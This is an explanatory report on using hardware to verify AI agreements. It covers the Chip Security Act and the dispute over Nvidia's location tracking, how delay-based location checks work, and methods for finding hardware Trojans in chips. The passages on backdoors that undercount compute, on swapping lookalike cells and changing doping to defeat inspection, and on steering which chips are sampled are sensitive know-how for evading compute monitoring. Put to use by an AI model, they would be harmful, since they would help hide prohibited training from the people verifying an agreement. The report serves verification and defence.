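A verifier facing a rival's AI chips cannot switch to domestic suppliers, because the chips belong to the rival. It would have to negotiate for the access that the Swiss authorities had as a customer. How much access it would need, and how much certainty that access would provide, depends on how the chips are inspected and made, so this premise remains open for now.

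### How much doubt is too much?

According to the last premise, the remaining doubt is enough reason not to rely on the verification. We can test this with assumed figures. Suppose the verifier initially sees a 20% chance that the prover is violating the agreement. An uncompromised chip catches 95% of violations and never raises a false alarm. Let b be the chance that a violator controls a working backdoor, which always produces a clean report.

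A clean report can come from a compliant prover (probability 0.8), a violator with a backdoor (0.2 × b), or a violator without a backdoor whose chip misses the violation (0.2 × (1 − b) × 0.05). The probability of a violation given a clean report is the sum of the two violator terms divided by the sum of all three, which simplifies to (0.01 + 0.19b) / (0.81 + 0.19b).

| Chance that a violator controls a backdoor (b) | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
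|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20% |

The clean report is worthless only at b = 1, where the verifier's estimate of the chance of a violation stays at 20%. At b = 0.1, the report still reduces that estimate to less than a fifth of its original value. This counts against the view that any possibility of a backdoor makes the chip useless.

Whether 3.5% is low enough depends on how much harm a missed violation would do. A verifier that could tolerate a 5% chance would need b to be below about 0.17. One that insisted on 2% would need b to be below about 0.03, and such a precise estimate of a rival's secret capabilities would be hard to defend. Scher and Thiergart want verification to raise the cost of violations by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. They add that weaker measures could still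 be useful, especially in combination.

In the table, b is the chance that a violator has a backdoor. A verifier that instead uses the share of all provers with a backdoor can underestimate the risk, because provers have more reason to cheat if they know their chips will hide it. Suppose that 10% of provers have a backdoor, that 65% of those cheat, and that 15% of the others do. The overall chance of a violation is still 20%, but b is about 0.33 rather than 0.1. After a clean report, the chance of a violation is 8.2%, more than twice the figure for b = 0.1.

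Collecting more reports from the same chips has a limited effect. If a violation lasts ten months and a chip without a backdoor has an independent 95% chance of detecting it each month, the reports will expose almost every violator without a backdoor, but violators with one will pass every time. If b, the chance that a violator has a backdoor, is 0.1, ten clean reports reduce the chance of a violation to 2.4%, and a thousand would not reduce it further.

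A single unrelated source of evidence can do better than that. Suppose whistleblowers would expose half of all violations, whether or not the chips had a backdoor. If b is 0.1, one clean chip report and silence from whistleblowers together leave a 1.8% chance of a violation. This is a good reason to combine methods, as Baker and colleagues propose. Their scheme has six largely independent layers, including on-chip functions, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. A partly trusted chip can contribute to such a system, as long as the other layers do not depend on it.

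The example assumes that no alarms are false, but whether an alarm is believed also depends on who designed the chip. If a Chinese-designed chip in China reported a violation, the United States could take the report seriously, because China would be best placed to subvert the chip and would not want to incriminate itself. With an American-designed chip in China, the United States could more readily believe clean reports. China could dismiss an alarm as an American fabrication, and a third country might not be able to tell who was right.

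A state that has a backdoor may also be afraid to use it. A single discovery could make a backdoor in the design useless everywhere, end the agreement and ruin the maker's exports. In the example, a b of 0.5 would fall to 0.25 if half of the violators with a backdoor did not dare to use it. The chance of a violation after a clean report would then fall from 11.6% to 6.7%.

The strength of this restraint depends on how the backdoor works. The NSA's implants had to communicate over the network, so someone watching the traffic might have noticed them. Crypto AG's machines did not need to send anything extra, because the agencies intercepted messages customers were already sending. An AI chip that undercounts its operations would be more like the Crypto AG machines. Someone could detect the undercount only by comparing it with another measurement, such as the chip's power use.

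A company that sells worldwide also has much more to lose from exposure than one that sells mainly at home to customers with few alternatives. A state that is unwilling to risk a valuable backdoor on routine spying might still use it for a training run it considered decisive. If investigators found the circuit, the maker could call it a design error.

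## The dispute over location tracking in Nvidia chips

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The summons turned a prover's fear that foreign chips might spy on it or shut down on command into a public dispute. Among its reasons, the regulator cited the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require exporters to track their AI chips abroad. Because the bill is public, the dispute raises the question of whether a publicly known control function can be a backdoor.

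### The bill, the summons and the denial

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced it in the House. They wanted to stop chip smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia. The chips are then relabeled and sent to China, and the shell company disappears.

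As introduced, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two stages, location verification within 180 days and then a study of whether further measures were feasible.

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It did not name the experts or describe any test. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the subject of the summons as "vulnerabilities and backdoors", so the complaint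 covered accidental flaws as well as deliberate functions.

In an AP report published by Fortune (2025), an Nvidia spokesperson replied that the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. The following week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial in English and Chinese. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was also addressed to Washington, since it argued against any law requiring backdoors or kill switches.

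Beijing was not reassured, and Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, particularly for government and national security work. China was also trying to build up its own chip industry, which may have been another motive besides security.

### How a delay-based check works

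Most of the argument is about one technique, delay-based location verification. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal must travel to the chip and back, each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur messages a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 25 through optical fibre, where light is slower.

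A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, since a congested network could delay the answer from a chip in the next building. A smuggler can make a chip look further away than it is, but not closer. A relay beside the server would not help the smuggler, because it would still have to wait for the distant chip to sign. But the check would fail if the smuggler extracted the chip's key and used it on a computer near the server.

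The reply shows which chip sent it, that the chip was switched on, and the farthest it could be from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Transformer notes that the method does not give an exact location or expose the data the chip is processing. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals do not penetrate data centres and are easy to fake.

Even so, the combined results could be sensitive, because whoever collected them could estimate how many advanced chips a country had and roughly where they were. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the US Commerce Department should be required to keep such records, partly because they could help verify a future treaty. A government that had not agreed to any treaty might regard the records as intelligence gathering.

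Cost estimates for location tracking are low. IAPS research reported by Transformer suggests that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. IAPS also estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's cloud servers instead, so new servers may not be necessary.

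### What the bill would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June its sponsor offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year, rather than 180 days, to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them.

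Timed replies to a landmark server are only one of the methods the June text permits. The department could also accept periodic on-site audits, or periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company or another company it trusts. The bill calls these statements attestations, but they come from a company, not a chip. An exporter could therefore in principle comply without changing the chip or its firmware. Summaries often leave out these alternatives. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, described it as requiring location verification mechanisms in advanced chips, and a Reuters report in The Standard said that chipmakers would have to track their processors.

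The June text of the bill states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch (a remote off-switch), a geofence (a function that stops a chip working outside an approved area), or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. This is weaker than a ban on such requirements, because it limits only what the bill orders and leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

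The text also provides for reviews, beginning within two years, of ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use. The department could then require stronger mechanisms, but would have to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks. A Chinese official who believed that location checks would lead to remote control could cite this provision.

Foster has announced a stricter proposal for 2027. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review, the proposal would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This resembles the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe. If the issuer could refuse to renew a licence, it could disable a chip by letting the licence expire.

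| Measure | What outsiders learn | What outsiders could do to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or company statement | Whether the declared chips are still there | Nothing |
| Delay-based location check | Which chip replied and how far away it can be | Nothing |
| Licence check, as Foster proposes | At least which chips have a licence | Restrict it by withholding a licence |
| Remote off-switch | Possibly nothing | Stop it at any time |

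The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had approved its inclusion in the final defence package on 3 December. Her sources said the negotiators had made minimal changes. But Congress had not yet published or passed the package, so the final wording could still differ from the June text.

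### Nvidia's own tracking software

While Congress was considering the bill, Nvidia developed its own location check, a software product called Fleet Intelligence. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated the software, which used the confidential computing functions of its latest chips and timed their communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers would install it voluntarily to monitor their chips, and Wccftech adds that Nvidia would host the data on its cloud portal.

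In July 2025 Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, and other groups asked Congress for a review of whether compulsory checks were technically feasible before any legislation. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill, calling its mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, although they never put this in writing. Infobae notes that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

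In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, assessed the bill's options. It found that the signal-based check was the cheapest, according to Infobae, and MIT Technology Review considers that check the hardest to evade. The government's own costs would be small whichever method it chose. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to require ten more full-time officials, at a total cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

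On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The software verifies the chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs already monitored and says the company will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties will be.

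Location checks now seem feasible for customers who cooperate, but smugglers could still evade them. A shell company could remove the software or disconnect the chips, and Nvidia would then know that the chips had stopped reporting but not where they had gone. If the company had also vanished, there would be no site to inspect.

### Arguments about built-in controls

In its post, Nvidia calls a kill switch wired into a chip "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Its example is the Clipper chip, an NSA encryption chip introduced in 1993. The government was to hold copies of each chip's key. Every conversation would carry an extra block of data, and officials could use those copies to recover the conversation's own key from it.

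The best-known flaw was that the receiving chip checked the extra block with a checksum of only 16 bits. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could find a false block that passed the check in about 65,000 attempts. The user could then use the encryption without giving the government access. The flaw undermined the government's control rather than the user's privacy, so it should worry a verifier at least as much as a buyer.

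The Clipper chip is a good argument against giving outsiders a way into a user's data, but a weaker one against a location check, which needs no such access. A thief with the government's copies of the Clipper keys could have read private conversations, while someone who took over a location check might learn roughly where a chip was. Transformer similarly notes that delay-based checks require neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

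Opponents such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warn, independently of the Clipper chip, that location verification would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that the chips power. Any added code may contain mistakes, so there is always some risk, but it should depend heavily on what the code can do. An attacker could do much less with a routine that signs a number and returns it than with one that can stop the chip. Even the bill's sponsor treats the question as partly open, since his June text requires the later reviews to examine whether each method might introduce new vulnerabilities.

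Supporters can point to the H100 demonstration, which Dorsey (2026) also cites in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation. The demonstration and the physics of the method are good evidence that engineers can build a narrow check, but they are not evidence about the rest of a particular chip.

Some of the supporters' evidence helps explain Beijing's suspicion. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the encryption key needed for location tracking. Supporters take this to mean that the checks would be cheap and quick to introduce. A Chinese regulator could conclude that Nvidia can make chips already in China send information about their owners with only a firmware update. That would be a reason for concern, but it does not show that the H20 contained such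 a function when the regulator made its accusation.

Nvidia distinguished hardware controls from "optional software features, controlled by the user". Its Fleet Intelligence software fit the second description when it was voluntary, but it is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds. Neither version is a backdoor, because Nvidia's customers know about the software, although the companies that rent computing time from them may not.

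Much of the remaining disagreement is about how buyers will react. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would look like growing American control over the technology. In Townhall, a former congressman compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

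Those sales show that Chinese buyers have an alternative, but not that they chose it because of location tracking, since American export limits and Beijing's own guidance also kept them away from Nvidia. Buyers elsewhere may be less worried. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

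### What a buyer could check

A buyer can examine the tracking software in some detail. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia has open-sourced the part that runs on the customer's machines, which reads data but does not change the machines' configuration. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system assesses location from server data and communication delays. The buyer's engineers could compile the published code themselves and log what it sends before encryption. If the logs contained only chip identities, health readings and replies to timing requests, the engineers would know that this program was not sending out model weights.

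Buyers could also test for some kinds of remote control. If a group of chips ran for months with no outside connection, the buyer would know that they did not need regular permission from Nvidia or the US government. This test would detect chips that had to renew a licence, but it could miss an off-switch with a hidden trigger.

Firmware is harder to check. A buyer who distrusts a new driver release can keep the old one and its firmware, but would miss security fixes and still be relying on firmware Nvidia wrote. Attestation would not show what either version does, and Converge Digest reports that Fleet Intelligence supports it only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That excludes the H20, which belongs to the older Hopper generation.

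Publishing the code for a location check therefore lets a buyer see that the function exists and what it sends. It does not show that the chip has no other functions, because nobody would publish the code for a secret one. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but documents alone cannot prove it. The Chinese regulator asked the company for supporting material, but someone would have to compare that material with the chip to establish that the silicon contained only the circuits described.

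## Inspecting finished chips

An inspector who has a chip's layout can compare it with photographs of the finished circuit. This can expose a change made at the foundry, but not a backdoor already in the layout.

Engineers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits for single jobs such as inverting a signal or storing a bit. The foundry supplies a library of several hundred types. The layout records the type and position of every cell, and filler cells, which do nothing, occupy the gaps. An inspector therefore only has to check whether each position holds the cell named in the layout, without working out what the circuit does.

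### From silicon to a map of cells

A chip's transistors lie beneath many layers of metal wiring. In conventional delayering, technicians remove the package, then polish or etch away one layer at a time, photographing what is underneath. They usually take these images with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) reports that an SEM can show even the latest transistors in detail. But an SEM can only examine an exposed surface, so technicians must first remove everything above the transistors.

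A shorter method is to photograph the chip from the back, which takes one set of pictures instead of one for each layer. Technicians turn the chip over, mill away most of the silicon, etch off the rest with choline hydroxide, and photograph the cells from underneath. The vias, tiny vertical metal connections, appear as bright dots. The pictures don't show the wiring on the far side of the cells, so an inspector who suspected a rerouted wire would still have to delayer the chip.

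The microscope produces many small overlapping pictures. Software stitches them into a mosaic, flips it because the camera was behind the chip, and stretches it to fit the coordinates in the layout file. It then cuts out a picture of every cell.

To find added cells, the test is to check for vias where a filler cell should be. A filler cell should contain none, so vias there suggest that someone has added a working cell. To find replaced cells, the software compares each working cell with a reference picture of the same type and flags those that differ too much. If several types look similar, it can compare the via patterns alone. An analyst then examines the flagged cells by eye.

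### A test on four chips

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, measured how well this works. Their chips came from four generations of manufacturing, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers meaning smaller features. A "red team" planted ten changes at random positions in each chip, four of them added cells and six replaced cells. It did this by editing the layout files, which creates the same mismatch as altering the silicon. A "blue team" then had to find the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The slides of the researchers' talk give these results:

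| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Changes missed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

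The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and its software needed no more than about five hours per chip. The false alarms were manageable, since an analyst who spent a minute on each could check all 360 from the 28 nm chip in six hours. Dust and debris, which affected 161 cells across the four chips, caused some of the false alarms.

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, and the researchers could not establish whether the pictures or the cells caused them. They suggested using a better microscope and better algorithms. In Ruhr University Bochum's press release about the study, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, co-author Steffen Becker said machine learning could probably find the changes they had missed.

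The red team also chose its changes at random, which a real attacker would not do. An attacker who knew how inspectors worked would look for a replacement that resembled the original cell.

### Gates that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same pictures to find out how many such replacements exist. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, they overlaid 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Dust and noise differ between examples, so the result is close to the type's true pattern.

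They scored the similarity of two patterns by dividing the number of vias that coincide by the number of distinct vias in the two patterns together, so identical patterns score 1. Two versions of an OR gate, for example, had 16 distinct vias, of which 12 coincided, giving a score of 0.75.

To inspect a chip, the researchers looked for cells that matched another cell type's pattern clearly better than the pattern of the type named in the layout. A stray bright speck makes a cell match every pattern slightly worse, so it should seldom cause a false alarm.

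This method detected all 24 replaced cells in the Puschner challenge, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software misclassified many bright specks as vias. The researchers report that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but their table shows a fall on only two. They recommend using the old and new methods together because the two fail for different reasons.

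They then compared all pairs of cell types that had the same width but different functions, since a cell of another width would not fit in the original's place. Five pairs had identical via patterns at 28 nm, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The 65 nm library had no identical pairs, but its closest pair had a similarity score of 0.97. The average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nm.

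Most of the closest pairs are logical opposites. In four of the five pairs that look identical at 28 nm, one cell inverts a signal and the other passes it on unchanged. An attacker who swapped one for the other would reverse a signal without changing the inspector's picture. The cell types in the five pairs occupy about 9,600 positions on the 28 nm chip. That is less than 1% of its cells, but Dorschel and colleagues confirmed in simulation that a small number of such swaps could disable a processor's access checks.

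The perfect score on the Puschner challenge is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because the red team's random choices happened not to include an identical pair. The new method's answer for such a pair would have been no better than a guess.

Sharper pictures may not solve this. Dorschel and colleagues had already removed most of the noise by combining 50 examples of each type, and the patterns were still the same. Machine learning that relies on the vias has the same limit. The older method, which compares whole pictures, also failed to separate most of the closest pairs.

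The researchers suspect that smaller processes force cells into more regular shapes, and they predict the problem will get worse in more advanced chips. This is plausible, but they had only one 28 nm library and none from newer processes.

Cells with the same vias can still differ in doping, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves. Some SEM techniques make doping visible, which might help tell such cells apart. Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting these pictures at uniform quality across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* cites an estimate that good pictures of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as pictures of a metal layer.

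Doping also matters because Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could build a Trojan by changing the doping alone. Huang writes that such changes would be invisible to most forms of inspection, including SEM. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on chip supply chains from a group that works on cryptocurrency systems, says that destructive methods have detected them. Both are probably right, because ordinary SEM images do not show doping but specialised ones can.

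Dorschel and colleagues propose the much easier remedy of leaving the lookalike cells out of the design. They told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm. The redesigned circuit was 0.013% larger, used 0.022% more power and lost 0.047% in timing. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. They also want foundries to give each cell type in a library a unique via pattern.

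This remedy must be applied before production, so it does not help with chips already in data centres. It also assumes that the attacker only swaps cells from the foundry's standard library, as a single employee with access to the files might. Dorschel and colleagues adopted this restriction because they think no defence is practical against an attacker with unlimited control of the factory. In verification between rival states, however, the suspect may be a foundry working for its own government, which could design a special cell with the expected pattern of vias but a different function. Excluding the lookalikes would make the foundry's task harder and give inspectors with doping-sensitive microscopes something to find, but it would not rule out a backdoor.

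### Methods that leave the chip intact

Delayering destroys the chip, so no chip in use has been delayered. An inspector could avoid this problem by imaging through the chip or measuring its behaviour.

#### X-rays

Ordinary X-ray machines show the size of a chip and the wires that connect it to its package, but they reveal little about the transistors because silicon is nearly transparent to X-rays. X-ray ptychography produces far sharper images. Researchers scan a narrow beam across overlapping spots, record how the X-rays scatter, and compute the chip's structure from the scattering. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images with details of 4 nm, made with X-rays from the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that collecting the data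 took 40 hours, which a brighter beam could in theory reduce to one hour.

Those 40 hours covered very little of the chip. The team collected about 14,000 image points a second, or 2 billion in total. At 4 nm each, these would fill a cube 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. The institute says advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the 80 billion transistors of an Nvidia H100 would occupy about 800 mm². Covering that area would take about 32 million such cubes, or more than 3,000 years even at one hour per cube. Researchers have also had to cut small cylinders out of chips to make three-dimensional images of this kind, so for now the method damages the chip.

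Laboratory machines are more accessible but much less sharp. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the resolution of commercial X-ray tomography tools at 300 nm to 1 micron. A research instrument has reached 177 nm, but on catalyst particles, not a chip. *Transition Edge Sensors* (2024) describes another type of instrument, in which an SEM's electron beam strikes a thin layer of metal and produces X-rays from a spot about 130 to 160 nm wide. SEM-based instruments have resolved details of 100 to 150 nm in chips, but only after more elaborate and destructive preparation. None of these machines could reliably distinguish individual vias in an advanced chip.

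#### Infrared light

Huang's method, Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) inspection, costs far less and works on a chip that is already soldered to its board. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nm, and ordinary digital cameras can detect some light in that range if their infrared filter is removed. Huang shone infrared lamps at the back of a chip and used modified consumer cameras to photograph the light that the lowest metal layer reflected. An exposure takes several seconds. An earlier team did similar work with a laser scanning machine that cost about a million dollars.

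Each pixel in Huang's pictures is about 1.1 to 1.9 microns wide. That is enough to count the large blocks on a chip and measure its memory arrays, but not to see individual logic gates, which are about 0.8 microns tall at 28 nm. A small backdoor could therefore go undetected. Flashbots estimates that a trigger that waits for one particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors. At the density of an advanced chip, 400 transistors fill about 4 square microns, or three pixels in his sharpest picture, and an attacker could scatter them.

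Huang proposes combining the camera with a self-test that takes extra circuitry to fake. The chip would mix data from its normal operation into the test result. A Trojan would have to track the same data to return the right result, and the designers could add data until the circuitry for doing so was large enough to photograph. Huang estimates that a few bits would be enough at 28 nm and that smaller processes would need more. Nobody has yet shown this on an AI chip, and the designers would have to build the test in from the start.

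The back of the chip must also be bare. Many chip packages already leave it exposed, but an inspector would have to remove an AI chip's cooling equipment. Flashbots adds that the method rules out some protective coatings and meshes that reveal tampering. A verifier might want these in addition to inspection, because the prover has the chips to itself for years.

#### Comparison with a golden chip

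The third approach is to measure a chip's behaviour. Testers give the same inputs to the suspect chip and to a golden chip, one known to be free of changes, and compare their power use or the time that signals take to cross the circuit. An added circuit draws a little current and may slow nearby circuits. The testers must decide whether any difference they find is larger than the normal variation between two chips of the same model.

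On a large chip, that variation can hide a large Trojan. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* reports that such measurements typically detect a Trojan only if it is no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, a Trojan would typically need at least 8 million transistors to be detected. Testers could detect smaller Trojans if they could run one small part of the chip at a time, but a dormant Trojan of a few hundred transistors would still be extremely hard to notice. Dorschel and colleagues recommend electrical tests as a cheap routine check, not as a substitute for physical inspection.

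A golden chip is also hard to obtain. If the foundry is suspect, so is every chip it has made, and a copy from another foundry would behave differently even without a Trojan. Comparing the suspect chips with one another would reveal a few that differ from the rest but, as Flashbots notes, not a Trojan that they all share. Testers could record a chip's electrical behaviour before delayering it. If they found no changes, the measurements could serve as the golden reference even though the chip had been destroyed. The reference would be only as reliable as the delayering, which can miss lookalike cells.

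| Method | Smallest detail | Speed | Equipment | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering or back-side SEM | Single vias | 23–53 hours for 1–2 mm² | Electron microscope, milling and etching tools | No |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | 40 hours for a tiny sample | Particle accelerator | Not at the finest detail |
| Laboratory X-ray tomography | 100 nm to 1 micron | Slower than at an accelerator | Laboratory instrument | Sometimes |
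| Infrared (IRIS) | 1–2 microns per pixel | Seconds per picture | Modified camera and lamps | Yes |
| Electrical comparison | About 1/10,000 of the design at best | Fast enough for routine use | Test equipment and a golden chip | Yes |

### How many chips to inspect

Because the sharpest methods are destructive, the verifier has to draw conclusions about a large number of chips from a sample. Let f be the share of chips that someone has altered, and d the chance that an inspection recognises an altered chip. One randomly chosen chip then exposes the alteration with probability f·d, and n chips all fail to expose it with probability (1 − f·d)<sup>n</sup>. If the verifier wants to detect the alteration with confidence c, this probability must be no more than 1 − c. Solving for n gives

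n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f·d)

rounded up to a whole chip. For a confidence of 95%:

| Share of chips altered (f) | Chance of recognising an altered chip (d) | Chips to inspect (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 598 |

Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, 299 chips would cost about $9 million and 2,995 would cost about $90 million, not including the cost of microscopes. Governments could afford either amount for a major agreement.

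#### A change in every chip

If a foundry alters a mask, every chip printed with that mask carries the change, so inspecting one chip would be enough if inspection always caught the change (d = 1). With f = 1 and d = 0.5, the formula gives five chips, but it assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success. That is reasonable if the inspector missed the change because of dust, since the dust will be somewhere else on the next chip. But if the attacker swapped two lookalike cells, they look alike on every chip, and the inspector could destroy a thousand chips without finding the swap. To detect a change present in every chip, the verifier should spend its money on examining a few chips very thoroughly and by different methods.

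*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors confirm the design of a small random sample of chips.

#### A change in a few chosen chips

An attacker could instead alter only a few chips, by paying for a second set of masks or by exchanging chips during packaging or shipping. The size of the sample then becomes the main limit. With ten altered chips among 100,000, inspectors would have to destroy about 26,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, even if they recognised every altered chip they examined. (The formula gives nearly 30,000, because it ignores the fact that the pool shrinks as inspectors remove chips.)

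The number of chips an attacker needs to alter depends on the purpose of the backdoor. To hide a large training run, the prover needs false reports from all the chips involved. If these were a tenth of its stock, 29 inspections would be enough at d = 1. But one altered chip might be enough to leak a model's weights or to forge messages from that chip. Sampling therefore protects the verifier against large-scale false reporting much better than it protects the prover against espionage.

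Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, derives a formula of the same form for a different kind of inspection, in which the verifier reads a chip's stored logs and looks for signs of tampering by the owner. His numbers show the same effect of scale. For an owner of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 24,300 samples a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run the size of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, but only 60 a year for a run about 400 times larger.

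#### Who chooses the sample

All these figures assume a random sample. A manufacturer that knew which chips were going to the inspectors could send them untampered ones, much as Crypto AG seems to have sold different machines to different customers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspectors checking for tampering specify the chips themselves by unique identifier, often at short notice. If they choose from chips already installed in the prover's data centres, the inspection also covers tampering during shipping.

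Flashbots goes further and proposes a public register of chips, with a random draw that assigns some to inspectors and the rest to buyers. The manufacturer then could not prepare specific chips for inspection or send an altered one to a particular customer. A state buying chips for a sensitive data centre might accept such a draw more readily than a company that had already paid for its order.

A positive finding could also lead to a dispute. An inspector can delayer a chip only once, and Flashbots points out that nothing in the pictures ties them to a particular chip. A manufacturer accused of planting a backdoor could say that the inspector had invented the evidence. Rival states would probably want their own experts in the laboratory during the work, and several spare chips from the same batch. The spares would settle the dispute if every chip in the batch had the change, but not if only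 the inspected chip had it.

### From test chips to AI chips

The largest area that Puschner and colleagues examined was about 2 mm², and their most advanced chip was several generations behind a current AI chip. At the speed they achieved at 28 nm, one microscope would take about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph 800 mm² once. Smaller features need finer pictures, and halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the time. This estimate is rough and based on university equipment, but the time required is long enough that nobody could simply repeat the experiment on an H100.

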